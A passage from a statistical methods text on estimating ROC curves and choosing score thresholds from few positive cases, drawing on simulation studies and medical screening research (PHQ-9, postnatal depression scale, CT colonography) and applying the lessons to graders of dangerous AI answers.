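The five curves fitted to the 48 invented answers give sensitivities from 2% to 62% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and nothing in the data shows which curve is closest to the true one. In a simulation, the statistician chooses the distributions of the positive and negative scores and therefore knows the true curve and the best threshold. The statistician usually draws several hundred samples, applies each method to all of them, and records the bias (how far off the estimates are on average) and the spread (how much they vary from sample to sample). The results hold only for distributions like the chosen ones.

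### The dispute over the binormal curve

Statisticians have disagreed about how much it matters when scores don't fit the binormal model. Hanley (1988), in *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves*, argued that when the scores are ratings, the binormal fit would differ too little from the true curve to matter in practice, even if that curve were a power law or came from binomial, Poisson or gamma distributions. He added that the variation from sampling cases would hide the misfit, and that a few rating categories can't distinguish the models even in a very large sample. But these last two points show only that the misfit is hard to detect, and it could still matter to someone who needs a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

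Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis*, tested the claim on continuous scores. They used 12 pairs of normal distributions and 18 pairs in which one or both groups were mixtures of normals, some skewed and some with two peaks. The true AUCs were about 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. For each pair they drew 1,000 samples with 40 positives and 40 negatives, and another 1,000 with 100 of each. With 40 cases per group, a standard test rejected normality in 67% of the samples from the highly skewed distributions.

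The binormal AUC was still nearly right. On the non-normal data its bias was usually below 0.01 and never above 0.023, while the bias of the empirical AUC was at most 0.003. These biases are small next to the standard deviation of the estimates from normal data, which was almost 0.06 with 40 cases per group and a true AUC of 0.75. Even on the two-peaked data, the binormal and empirical AUCs from the same sample always differed by less than 0.05. The standard errors were less reliable. On the non-normal data with 40 cases per group, both methods overstated the true spread by up to 73%, which makes confidence intervals too wide.

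On the other side, Goddard and Hinberg (1990), in *Receiver operator characteristic (ROC) curves and non-normal data*, compared several test kits for prostate cancer. Their conclusions differed in important ways depending on whether they assumed that the results were normal, that the logarithms of the results were normal, or neither. Walsh (1997), in *Limitations to the Robustness of Binormal ROC Curves*, examined how a wrong model and the placement of the decision thresholds affect the results. Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how the analyst fits the curve, what they want to read from it, and where the thresholds lie.

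### Fitting raw scores or ranks

According to Hajian-Tilaki and colleagues, the distortion Goddard and Hinberg warned of arises when the analyst calculates a mean and standard deviation from each group's raw scores. Hajian-Tilaki and colleagues instead used Metz's LABROC program, which works from ranks. They attributed the close agreement between their two methods mainly to both discarding the original scale.

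Colak, Mutlu and colleagues (2012) show how much this choice matters in a later simulation, *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*. They drew 1,000 samples of each size from two lognormal distributions with a true AUC of 0.850. Their parametric method fitted normal distributions to the raw scores. Their semiparametric method also fitted a binormal curve, but by regression on comparisons between every positive and every negative, so it used only the order of the scores. The table gives the average AUC, with the root mean square error (a typical error that combines bias and spread) in brackets.

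| Cases in each group | Binormal, raw scores | Binormal, order only | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.754 (0.113) | 0.822 (0.079) | 0.848 (0.073) |
| 25 | 0.746 (0.116) | 0.835 (0.059) | 0.851 (0.056) |
| 50 | 0.734 (0.127) | 0.843 (0.038) | 0.851 (0.038) |
| 100 | 0.721 (0.133) | 0.846 (0.026) | 0.851 (0.026) |

The raw-score fit gets worse as the sample grows. With unlimited data, its AUC would converge to about 0.70, because a lognormal distribution has a very different shape from a normal one with the same mean and standard deviation. The logarithms of the scores are normal, so the true curve is exactly binormal and the error comes entirely from fitting on the wrong scale.

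Colak and colleagues also tried uniform distributions. With 100 cases per group, the raw-score binormal fit gave an AUC of 0.850 and the empirical AUC was 0.834. They judged the binormal fit less biased because they took the true value to be 0.850. But direct calculation from the two uniform distributions they specify gives 0.834, so the empirical AUC was right and the binormal fit was 0.016 too high.

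Fitting by rank is difficult in practice with graded scores, because a grader's marks come in fixed categories. LABROC can choose categories that spread the points along the curve, so it produced a usable fit for every sample in the 1997 study. In an earlier investigation that Hajian-Tilaki and colleagues cite, 16% to 37% of data sets with few rating categories were degenerate.

### The AUC can be right when the tail is wrong

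Hajian-Tilaki and colleagues judged the binormal model by its AUC and warned that sensitivity at a particular false-positive rate might be affected more than the AUC. A calculation with a known curve shows that it can be, and that the location of the thresholds also matters.

Suppose the contaminated binormal model is true, with 30% of dangerous answers going unnoticed and the impressions of the rest shifted upwards by 2.5 standard deviations. The true AUC is 0.823. Suppose also that the grader uses only three marks, so the curve has two points between the corners, and that there are enough data to locate both exactly. A binormal curve can always pass through two such points.

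If the two thresholds have false-positive rates of 10% and 50%, the fitted AUC is 0.820, almost exactly right. But the fitted sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is 31%, when the true figure is 19%. With thresholds at 1% and 10%, the fitted AUC is less accurate, at 0.842, but the fitted sensitivity is more accurate, at 24%. An evaluator who wants few false alarms therefore needs marks that distinguish among the highest-scoring harmless answers, even if spreading the marks more evenly would give a more accurate AUC.

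### Kernel and log-concave estimates

Some methods smooth the curve without assuming a formula for it. A kernel estimate replaces each observed score with a small bump, usually bell-shaped, and adds the bumps to get a smooth distribution for each group. The analyst then computes the ROC curve from the two distributions. If the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, is too small, the curve stays jagged, and if it is too large, the two distributions overlap too much.

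A log-concave estimate needs no bandwidth. It assumes that the logarithm of each group's density is concave, so the density has a single peak and tails no heavier than an exponential distribution's. Normal, uniform, logistic and exponential distributions qualify, as do many skewed ones. The estimate is the log-concave density that makes the data most probable. Lognormal scores don't satisfy the condition but their logarithms do, so the analyst has to choose a suitable scale, as with a raw-score binormal fit.

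*A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* compared both methods with the binormal curve (again fitted to raw scores) and the empirical curve. The simulation drew 500 samples with 100 cases per group from each of eight pairs of distributions, and another 500 with 20 cases per group from each of four of those pairs. The error measure was the average squared difference between the estimated and true curves at 100 evenly spaced false-positive rates.

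On normal data, the kernel and log-concave estimates were both more accurate than the empirical curve and only slightly less accurate than the binormal one. With 100 cases per group and means one standard deviation apart, their typical error was about 15% smaller than the empirical curve's. They were also more accurate than the empirical curve when one or both groups had skewed gamma distributions, and when both had logistic distributions, which are symmetric but not normal. The binormal curve did worse in these cases.

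The remaining pairs violated the log-concave assumption. The kernel estimate was clearly better for very heavy-tailed Lomax distributions. The two methods performed about equally for moderately heavy tails and for a mixture of two normals with the same centre but different spreads. Overall, the log-concave estimate kept an advantage in the small samples. The simulation left out two-peaked distributions, for which a log-concave estimate makes little sense.

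The scores of dangerous answers could plausibly have two peaks. If a grader recognises only some of them as dangerous and gives the rest a 0, the scores will form two clusters, and a log-concave estimate will fill in the gap between them. A kernel estimate is safer in that case, although on a scale from 0 to 10 its bumps extend below 0 and above 10 unless the analyst corrects for this.

Neither method has been shown to estimate the far left of the curve well. The simulation used evenly spaced false-positive rates, so only about one in a hundred was 1% or lower, and a method could do badly there and still score well overall. The basic log-concave estimate also assigns zero probability to scores above the highest observed. In the invented data the highest harmless score was 8, so the estimated false-positive rate for any threshold above 8 would be zero, the same as on the empirical curve.

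### Errors in the threshold itself

A more accurate curve does not guarantee a more accurate threshold. Ghosal measured the error in the threshold directly, using seven ways of generating data, three levels of AUC and groups of 50, 100 or 500, with 1,000 samples for each combination. Ghosal estimated the curve with five methods: empirical, kernel, binormal, and a parametric and a semiparametric model of placement values (the share of negatives that score higher than a given positive).

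Ghosal applied four criteria for the best threshold to each estimated curve: the Youden index, the distance to the top left corner, the product of sensitivity and specificity, which is maximised, and the index of union, which selects the threshold where sensitivity and specificity are both as close as possible to the AUC. When both groups are normal with equal spread, the correct threshold under all four criteria is midway between the group means. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki warn that the Youden index may give a different threshold from the other three when the scores are skewed.

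Some of the published errors are doubtful. For the normal data with unequal spread and the lowest AUC, the correct thresholds are about −0.64 for the Youden index, −0.07 for the distance to the corner, −0.11 for the product and 0.09 for the index of union. Adding the median errors that Ghosal reports for the empirical curve (0.726, 0.163, 0.200 and 0.013) gives about 0.1 in every case, which is the average of all the positive and negative scores. The same happens with the lognormal and gamma data, and the kernel thresholds are similar. It looks as if the procedure returned this average instead of the best threshold, so the study can't show how well the empirical and kernel curves locate the best threshold.

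Three of the seven ways of generating data also have problems. The formulas given for the two "mixed" ones describe single normal distributions. The third produces scores by squaring normal variables, some of which are negative. Squaring changes their order, which explains why even the empirical AUC appears to be biased by −0.17 at the middle level.

The remaining results for the binormal and semiparametric models are more informative. The table shows the errors in the Youden threshold with 100 cases in each group. The AUCs and correct thresholds follow from Ghosal's distributions. The figures in brackets are interquartile ranges, the width of the band containing the middle half of the errors.

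| Scores | True AUC | Correct threshold | Median error, binormal | Median error, semiparametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal spread | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.01 (0.65) | 0.01 (0.65) |
| Normal, equal spread | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.00 (0.14) | 0.00 (0.14) |
| Normal, equal spread | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.10) |
| Lognormal | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1.77 (2.85) | 0.46 (4.22) |
| Lognormal | 0.79 | 1.43 | 1.59 (0.63) | 0.92 (2.42) |
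| Lognormal | 0.91 | 5.99 | 3.33 (0.93) | 3.21 (4.98) |
| Gamma | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.04 (0.13) |
| Gamma | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.08 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.10) |
| Gamma | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.15 (1.27) |

On the lognormal data, the binormal model fitted to raw scores typically puts the threshold far too high. At the middle level of AUC, the correct threshold catches 82% of positives with a false-positive rate of 36%. The typical binormal threshold, about 3.02, catches only 44%, with a false-positive rate of 13%. The semiparametric model has a smaller median error, but its estimates vary so widely that any single one could be worse.

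The worst combination was the Youden index with a low AUC and skewed scores. Ghosal reports roughly the same trends at 50 and 500 cases per group as at 100, so this combination presumably did badly at 50 too, with more spread. For a well-behaved estimate, halving the sample increases the spread by about 40%. Thresholds chosen by the other three criteria varied less. On the normal data with the lowest AUC, the binormal threshold had an interquartile range of 0.11 when chosen by distance to the corner, compared with 0.65 when chosen by the Youden index.

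A large error in the threshold can have little effect on the Youden index. On those same normal data, the index is almost flat near its peak, so moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.42 reduces it only from 0.080 to 0.076. The same move lowers the false-positive rate from 46% to 34%, which matters to anyone who has to deal with each false alarm.

The error in the AUC also does not show how good the threshold is. On the gamma data with the highest AUC, the binormal estimate of the AUC was 0.164 too low, but its typical threshold had a true Youden index of 0.75, close to the best possible value of 0.77. On the lognormal data at the middle level, the estimate was only 0.086 too low, but the index at the chosen threshold was 0.31, well below the best possible value of 0.46. An evaluator who has checked the AUC of a fitted curve therefore still needs to check the threshold.

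### How large optimism can be

Even a well-placed threshold will look better than it is if the evaluator tests it on the data that selected it. Ghosal cites Leeflang and colleagues (2008) for this effect, which is strongest in small samples. Its size is easy to calculate for a grader whose scores carry no information. The true Youden index is then zero at every threshold, so any positive value at the selected threshold is pure optimism. With n positives, n negatives and no ties, every ordering of the cases is equally likely, and counting the orderings gives

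average highest Youden index = (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / (2n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n cases out of 2n. The same kind of counting works for groups of unequal size.

| Positives | Negatives | Average highest Youden index with a useless grader |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.22 |
| 8 | unlimited | 0.20 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.04 |

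With eight dangerous answers and 40 harmless ones, a useless grader would therefore appear on average to have a Youden index of 0.22. With 24 of each, this would fall to 0.16, whereas keeping the eight dangerous answers and collecting unlimited harmless ones would lower it only to 0.20. All the simulations above used groups of equal size, which Ghosal lists as a limitation. They therefore understate the problem for an evaluator with few positives, even when the total number of cases is the same. The optimism is smaller on a scale with few possible scores, because there are fewer thresholds to choose from.

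Even with a perfect grader, the observed sensitivity overestimates the true sensitivity on average, though by less. Suppose every dangerous answer outscores every harmless one, and the evaluator sets the threshold at the lowest score among eight dangerous answers. The observed sensitivity is then 100%. A new dangerous answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to ninth among the nine scores, so it falls below the threshold one time in nine, and the true sensitivity averages 89%. With 50 dangerous answers, it would average 98%.

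Evaluators can reduce optimism in several ways, one of which is to smooth the curve so that a single score can no longer create a peak. In the invented data, the highest Youden index is 0.75 on the empirical curve and 0.73 on the binormal curve fitted to the means and standard deviations. This change is small, and a fitted curve with the wrong shape adds its own error.

Cross-validation makes a larger difference here. The evaluator leaves out one answer, selects the threshold using the other 47, checks whether that threshold classifies the omitted answer correctly, and repeats this for all 48. Leaving out the dangerous answer that scored 4 moves the best threshold to 5, which misses it. Leaving out the dangerous answer that scored 2 keeps the threshold at 4, which misses that answer too. The other six dangerous answers are still classified correctly, so the sensitivity drops from 7/8 to 6/8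 while the false-positive rate stays at 5/40, and the Youden index falls from 0.75 to 0.625. This correction leaves the chosen threshold at 4, and it is very imprecise because it comes entirely from one answer.

For the bootstrap correction, the evaluator draws a new sample with replacement from each group, selects the best threshold for it, and subtracts that threshold's Youden index in the original data from its index in the new sample. The average difference over many repetitions is the estimated optimism. This estimate tends to be too small because each new sample contains, on average, about two-thirds of the original eight positives, so the original data are not an independent test.

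Testing the threshold on separate answers would remove the optimism completely. With eight positives, that could mean using four to select the threshold and four to test it, so each positive test answer would count for 25 percentage points of sensitivity.

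## Evidence from medical tests on real patients

Real scores may not follow any of the distributions that statisticians use in simulations. Researchers who study depression questionnaires avoid this problem by treating a very large collection of real patients as the whole population and finding the best threshold in it. They then draw thousands of small samples from the collection and check how often the best threshold in a sample matches the one for the whole population.

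### Thresholds for two depression questionnaires

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) covers nine symptoms and is scored from 0 to 27. Doctors traditionally count 10 or more as a positive screen. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, used the combined records of 44,503 people from 100 earlier studies, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. The scores resemble those of a dangerous-capability test. People without depression had a median score of 3, with a long tail of higher scores, while the scores of people with depression spread widely around an average of 13. In the full data, the Youden index peaked at a threshold of 8, where sensitivity was 80.4% and specificity was 82.0%.

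Levis and colleagues then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and picked the threshold with the highest Youden index in each, which is how most studies of such questionnaires choose a threshold. Each sample contained about ten people with depression. The chosen thresholds ranged from 2 to 21. Only 17% of the samples gave the population value of 8, and 45% came within one point of it. With 1,000 people per sample, about 100 of them with depression, the thresholds still ranged from 5 to 11. A third of those samples gave exactly 8, and 79% came within one point.

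An earlier study, *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021), found much the same for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which doctors use during pregnancy and after birth. It drew samples from data on 13,255 women, 1,625 of whom had major depression. The best threshold in the full data was 11. Samples of 100 women gave thresholds from 5 to 17, and 30% of these samples gave 11. Samples of 1,000 gave thresholds from 8 to 13, and 71% gave 11.

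The following table shows the average error in sensitivity, in percentage points, compared with the sensitivity at the best threshold in the full data.

| People per sample | Average number of cases (PHQ-9, postnatal scale) | PHQ-9, threshold chosen from the sample | PHQ-9, threshold fixed at 8 | Postnatal scale, threshold chosen from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10, 12 | +6.4 | −0.8 | +6.5 |
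| 200 | 20, 25 | +4.9 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| 500 | 51, 61 | +2.2 | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| 1,000 | 102, 123 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 |

The average error in specificity was never much more than one point. This is because people without depression outnumber those with it by at least seven to one, so lowering the threshold to catch one more case often raises sensitivity a lot and lowers specificity only a little.

Fixing the threshold beforehand removed almost all of the bias, but estimates from small samples are still imprecise. With ten cases and a true sensitivity of 80.4%, the standard error of the estimated sensitivity is about 12.6 percentage points, twice the average bias from choosing the threshold on the same data.

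The figure of 6.4 points also understates the optimism. In the samples of 100 people, the Youden index at the chosen threshold averaged 0.694, compared with 0.624 at the best threshold in the full data. No threshold can do better than 0.624 in the full data and most do worse, so the average optimism was more than 0.07. Results also varied a lot between samples. In the postnatal samples of 100 women that gave a threshold between 5 and 8, estimated sensitivity was 16 points above the population value and specificity was nearly 20 points below it. Much of that difference would also appear in a clinic that used such a threshold, because a lower threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms.

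### Different thresholds for different groups

Researchers who find an unusual threshold often conclude that their patients need a separate threshold. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, of which 76% found a non-standard threshold. Of those, 40% recommended using it for their population. Bhandari and colleagues looked at 14 recent studies of the postnatal scale and found none that attributed an unusual threshold to a small sample.

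Chance alone can often explain why studies find different best thresholds. The 100 original PHQ-9 studies found thresholds from 3 to 18, a narrower range than that from random samples of 100 people drawn from a single population. Half of the original studies had fewer than 194 participants. The spread of published thresholds is therefore poor evidence that the best threshold differs between groups, although it may still differ. Likewise, an evaluator who finds the best threshold to be 4 for answers about chemistry and 7 for answers about hacking, with ten dangerous answers of each kind, has little reason to use two thresholds.

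As in the invented data, the AUC is much steadier than the threshold. The review *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9* found chosen thresholds from 5 to 12 in studies whose AUCs were all between 0.86 and 0.92. In *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters in hepatocellular carcinoma and non-malignant chronic liver disease*, a study of a blood marker for liver cancer, the bootstrap estimate of the optimism in the AUC was less than 0.001, but the 95% interval for the best threshold ran from 59 to 716 units, a factor of twelve.

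### Radiologists who hardly used the bottom of the scale

A radiologist's confidence rating is closer to a grader's mark than a questionnaire total is, because one person forms an overall impression and turns it into a number instead of adding up nine answers. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) analysed such ratings in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Ten radiologists looked for polyps, the growths from which bowel cancer develops, on CT scans of the colon. They all read the scans of the same 107 patients twice, once with detection software and once without. The reference standard for each patient was a diagnosis agreed by two of three other radiologists after they saw the report of a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon directly. By this standard, 60 patients had polyps and 47 did not.

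The radiologists were supposed to score each suspicious spot from 1 to 100, with 25 or more for likely polyps and lower scores for spots that were probably something else. Each patient's score was the highest score given to any of their spots. In practice the radiologists scored only what they took to be polyps, mostly with high confidence, because a normal colon contains too many irregularities to score them all. The statistician entered a zero for every patient without a score, and zero became the most common score for every radiologist.

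Mallett and colleagues compare the result to rainfall records, which have many dry days and varying amounts of rain on the wet ones. Rainfall models often have two parts, one for whether it rains and one for how much. If most answers get a zero, an evaluator could treat marks the same way, first comparing how many dangerous and harmless answers score above zero and then comparing the marks of those that do.

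The zeros left most of the ROC curve without data. Patients who scored zero contribute only to the top right corner of the plot, and only 15% to 47% of patients, depending on the reader, contributed to the rest. Without the software, the median reader raised false alarms for 2 of the 47 patients without the condition. This reader's data therefore stop at a false-positive rate of 4.3%, and the curve to the right of that point is extrapolated.

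As in the textbook case with a single ROC point, very different curves then fit the data equally well. If this reader found polyps in half of the patients who had them, the AUC could be from about 0.5 to 0.98. Drawing a straight line to the top right corner would give an AUC of about 0.73.

The table shows the areas that three methods gave for five of the radiologists when they read without the software. One of the two fitting programs fits the ordinary binormal curve, and the other fits the proper binormal curve, which cannot dip below the diagonal.

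| Reader | Empirical AUC | Binormal program | Proper binormal program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 4 | not calculated | no fit | 1 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

For reader 5, the two programs' AUCs differ by 0.17, whereas two imaging tests in a published study typically differ by about 0.07. An AUC of 0.469 is possible only if part of the curve lies below the diagonal, so the first program must have fitted a curve with a hook. Reader 4 had no false alarms, so the first program could not fit a curve and the second estimated perfect performance. Yet this reader must have missed at least 13% of the patients with polyps, because the software later raised the reader's sensitivity by 13 percentage points. The programs agree on readers 1 and 3, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate, because both assume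 that readers' impressions are normally distributed and both extrapolate.

A couple of false alarms could also move the fitted area in the wrong direction. When reader 4 used the software, two healthy patients got scores of 40 and 50, and the fitted AUC was 0.84. Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, which makes the reader's performance worse, but the fitted AUC rose to 0.96. The empirical AUC cannot rise when a healthy patient's score goes up. The fitted AUC probably rose because the false alarms now ranked above many of the correct detections. Those detections formed a steep climb at the end of the data, and the fitted curve continued upwards from there.

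Mallett and colleagues chose these five readers because they best illustrated the problems, so the other five presumably had milder problems. Still, the choice of measure affected the verdict on the software. The software raised sensitivity by 13 to 22 points for four of the five readers and lowered their specificity by 4 to 15 points. The fifth reader gained 4 points of specificity with no loss of sensitivity. All five therefore had a higher Youden index with the software, but the fitted AUC fell for three.

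Mallett and colleagues prefer to compare the sensitivity and specificity of the decisions radiologists make. Some defenders of the AUC reply that the software only moved readers to another point on the same curve. Even if so, an evaluator who needs a threshold has to choose among the points that the grader's scores make available. If almost every harmless answer scores zero, those points all lie near the left edge of the plot, and the evaluator can read them off the empirical curve without fitting a model.

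### How medicine copes with few cases

The simplest remedy is to use a threshold from earlier work unchanged. *Depression Screening and Patient Outcomes in Cancer*, a systematic review, found nine studies, with 14 to 40 cases each, that chose their own thresholds for the same depression scale. Those thresholds ranged from 5 to 11. Three other studies used standard thresholds of 8 or 11 and reported sensitivities of only 7% to 50%. The standard thresholds may have been too high for cancer patients, but because these studies kept them fixed, their results could show the problem.

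Testing the threshold on new cases is a stronger check. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a test for a viral disease in cats, applied a threshold of 7.54, fixed in advance, to a new group of cats. The threshold had a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 88.1%, and no other threshold gave a higher Youden index in that group. In 95% of resamples of the same group, the best threshold fell between 3.62 and 17.42. The group was therefore large enough to confirm a threshold but too small to choose one reliably.

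Many researchers don't test their methods on new patients. Dirand, Frouin and Buvat (2019), in *A downsampling strategy to assess the predictive value of radiomic features*, examined 189 papers that used measurements from medical scans to sort patients into groups. Only 93 tested their method on patients not used to build it, and only 19 of those took the test patients from a different cohort. Dirand and colleagues also chose thresholds for single measurements on subsets of two large cohorts. The average Youden index fell as they added patients, as one would expect if optimistic bias had inflated it in the small subsets.

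Resampling is an easier substitute if each resample repeats the choice of threshold. *Predicting red breast syndrome after ADM-assisted breast reconstruction* reports an optimism of −0.001 from 2,000 resamples. The paper warns that the cutoffs in its score had already been chosen using the original data, so this figure leaves out the optimism from that choice.

Researchers tend to plan sample size around the accuracy they hope for. In *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), Antonia Zapf and Annika Hoyer give the example of a study whose researchers expected a sensitivity of 91% but found 75.8%. By the usual formula, measuring a sensitivity of 91% to within ten percentage points takes 32 positive cases, while measuring one of 75.8% as precisely takes 71. Zapf and Hoyer propose recalculating the sample size partway through a study.

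No single study can supply thousands of cases, so researchers pool the records of individual patients, as Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021) did for the PHQ-9 in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*. With every patient's score, they can calculate accuracy at every threshold. Published summaries don't allow this, because researchers tend to report only the thresholds that did well in their own sample. The best threshold is likely to be lower in samples where the questionnaire happened to work poorly and higher where it worked well. Levis and colleagues note that pooling such reports underestimates sensitivity below the standard threshold and overestimates it above. Sensitivity can even seem to rise with the threshold, which is impossible in complete data.

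They advise reporting accuracy at every possible threshold. On a scale from 0 to 10, this takes a table of eleven rows showing the number of positives and negatives at each mark, like the one for the 48 invented answers. If the table is published, others can add their own cases to it, as long as they use the same marking scheme and definition of a dangerous answer.

### Limits set from healthy people alone

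Laboratories often have to set a limit for a blood test without results from anyone who has the disease. They then use a reference interval, which is usually the middle 95% of results from people selected as healthy, so 5% of healthy people fall outside it by design (*The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*). If only high values are worrying, a single upper limit is enough. *A preliminary study on the reference intervals of serum tumor marker* set most of its limits at the 95th percentile of results from apparently healthy older people and then checked them on 2,780 others.

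The standard advice is to test at least 120 people, which *An innovative approach based on real-world big data mining* gives as the minimum for a 90% confidence interval around a reference limit without assuming a distribution. The highest result in the sample can serve as the upper end of the interval only if it probably exceeds the true 97.5th percentile. Meeting that condition requires at least 119 people, by the formula that gave 59 positives for a 5% miss rate.

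The 40 harmless answers in the invented data are far too few to reliably keep the false-positive rate at or below 2.5%. Even a threshold set above the highest of 40 untied scores has a 36% chance of exceeding that rate.

The minimum sample is enough to calculate a confidence interval around each limit, but that interval may be wide. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* recommends that it be less than a fifth as wide as the reference interval. About 55 people may be enough for this if the results are normally distributed, but strongly skewed results may require far more than 120. *Development of a formula for estimated glomerular filtration rate in pregnant women* describes laboratory guidelines that allow as few as 20 people if no more can be found, followed by a check that at least 95% of results from 20 or more new people fall inside the reference interval. This check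 is lenient, because an interval that excluded 10% of healthy people would still pass 39% of the time with 20 new people.

This approach suits an evaluator who has many harmless answers and no dangerous ones. With 299 independent harmless answers, a threshold set just above their highest score has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The threshold may still miss every dangerous answer, because harmless answers can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

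### Unrepresentative patients and imperfect diagnoses

Metz raised the problem that a test's accuracy depends on the mix of patients, which medical researchers call spectrum bias. A study that compares only severely ill people with perfectly healthy ones makes a test look better than it would in a clinic. In one study from the review of depression screening in cancer, the true-positive rate fell from 21% to 7% when patients who were already receiving treatment were excluded. The drop may partly reflect how few undetected cases there were, but screening is meant to find those cases. Problems with patient selection are also common. In a review of a liver fibrosis test in the MEMTAB abstracts, 45% of 11 studies had a high risk of bias from patient selection.

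The effect can be large. Suppose the scores of harmless answers follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is set at a 5% false-positive rate. If the dangerous answers in the test score three standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread, sensitivity is 91%. If the dangerous answers in real use score only one and a half standard deviations higher, sensitivity is only 44%. The choice of harmless answers can also mislead. A grader that never flags a cake recipe may often flag an answer to a legitimate question about vaccine research, so an evaluator who collects only harmless answers like the recipe will set the threshold too low.

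The diagnosis itself can also be wrong. For the PHQ-9, the best threshold depends on the interview used to diagnose depression. Levis and colleagues report that it was 10 in studies with semi-structured interviews, which they call the gold standard, and 8 in studies with fully structured interviews, which lay people can carry out. In *Validation of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale against both DSM-5 and ICD-10*, Smith-Nielsen, Matthey and colleagues (2018) suspected that differing diagnostic criteria might explain some of the variation in the scale's thresholds, and tested its Danish version against both sets.

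Errors in the reference standard distort results most when positives are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and a panel of specialists correctly identifies 90 of them but also labels 45 of the 900 harmless answers dangerous. Suppose also that a grader has a true sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and that its errors are independent of the panel's. Of the 135 answers that the panel calls dangerous, the grader flags 81 of the 90 dangerous ones and about 4.5 of the 45 harmless ones, so its measured sensitivity is 63%. If the grader instead flags all 45 of the harmless answers that the panel mislabelled, it flags 126 of the 135, and its measured sensitivity is 93%. An imperfect panel can therefore make a grader's measured sensitivity too low or too high, depending on whether the grader makes the same errors.

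One check is to leave out the least certain positives. *Rapid PCR-based diagnosis of superficial mycoses with ROC-optimized cutoffs*, a study of fungal skin infections, counted some patients as infected on clinical grounds alone, including their response to treatment, and then repeated the analysis without them. An evaluator could similarly drop every answer the panel disagreed on and see whether the threshold moves. With eight positives, though, dropping even one may move it by chance alone.

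### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Grading single AI answers is much like screening patients for depression with the PHQ-9 questionnaire. In both cases, scores are whole numbers on a bounded scale, most negatives score near the bottom, positives are scarce, and experts can examine each case. A scale from 0 to 10 has fewer possible thresholds than the PHQ-9, so the chosen threshold has less room to vary between samples. But ten dangerous answers are no more informative than ten depressed patients, and they will be less informative if several come from the same prompt.

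The comparison with patients mostly fails for whole AI models. Patients are numerous, and you can learn little about one person's depression from a stranger's. There are far fewer AI models, and many share training data, methods or an immediate predecessor. Ten dangerous models from two families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, would provide about as much information as three independent models. A reference interval would need at least 119 independent models that lack the capability. Some of these could be older models, but a new model may score above the interval simply because it is better at most tasks.

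Another difference is that the PHQ-9 questionnaire stayed the same throughout the more than 18 years covered by the search for studies, so scores from early studies could still help set a threshold for patients today. AI developers replace their models within months, and evaluators rewrite tests once they become easy for models, so old scores are no longer on the same scale as new ones. Doctors can also use a diagnostic interview or a colonoscopy to establish who is ill. The nearest equivalent for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon may be a trial with human participants. An evaluator can still fix a threshold for models in advance, as doctors do, but would have only a handful of independent models on which to test it.

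## How errors by graders change the curve and the threshold

The same answer may get a different mark if the grader marks it again a week later or a colleague marks it. The effect of grading errors on the ROC curve depends on whether they are random, shift every mark by the same amount, or vary with something like writing style. The labels that separate dangerous answers from harmless ones can also be wrong.

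### Random error

Suppose that error-free scores would be normal in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, and that dangerous answers would score 2 higher on average. The difference between a random dangerous answer and a random harmless one then has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1, so

AUC = Φ(2 / √2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921

Now let the grader add random error with half the variance found within each group. The means stay where they were, but each group's variance rises from 1 to 1.5:

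AUC = Φ(2 / √3) = Φ(1.155) = 0.876

Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, give the general relation, which they trace to Faraggi and Reiser. If θ² is the error variance divided by the error-free variance within the groups, then

Φ⁻¹(observed AUC) = Φ⁻¹(true AUC) / √(1 + θ²)

The loss is more serious at low false-positive rates. In the same example, sensitivity falls from 64% to 50% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and from 37% to 24% at a rate of 1%.

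Real scores behave similarly. Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, added simulated error to the raw readings of a blood test for brucellosis in 126 infected and 656 uninfected cattle and water buffalo. Random error with a standard deviation of 0.12 lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.959, and doubling the standard deviation lowered it to 0.933.

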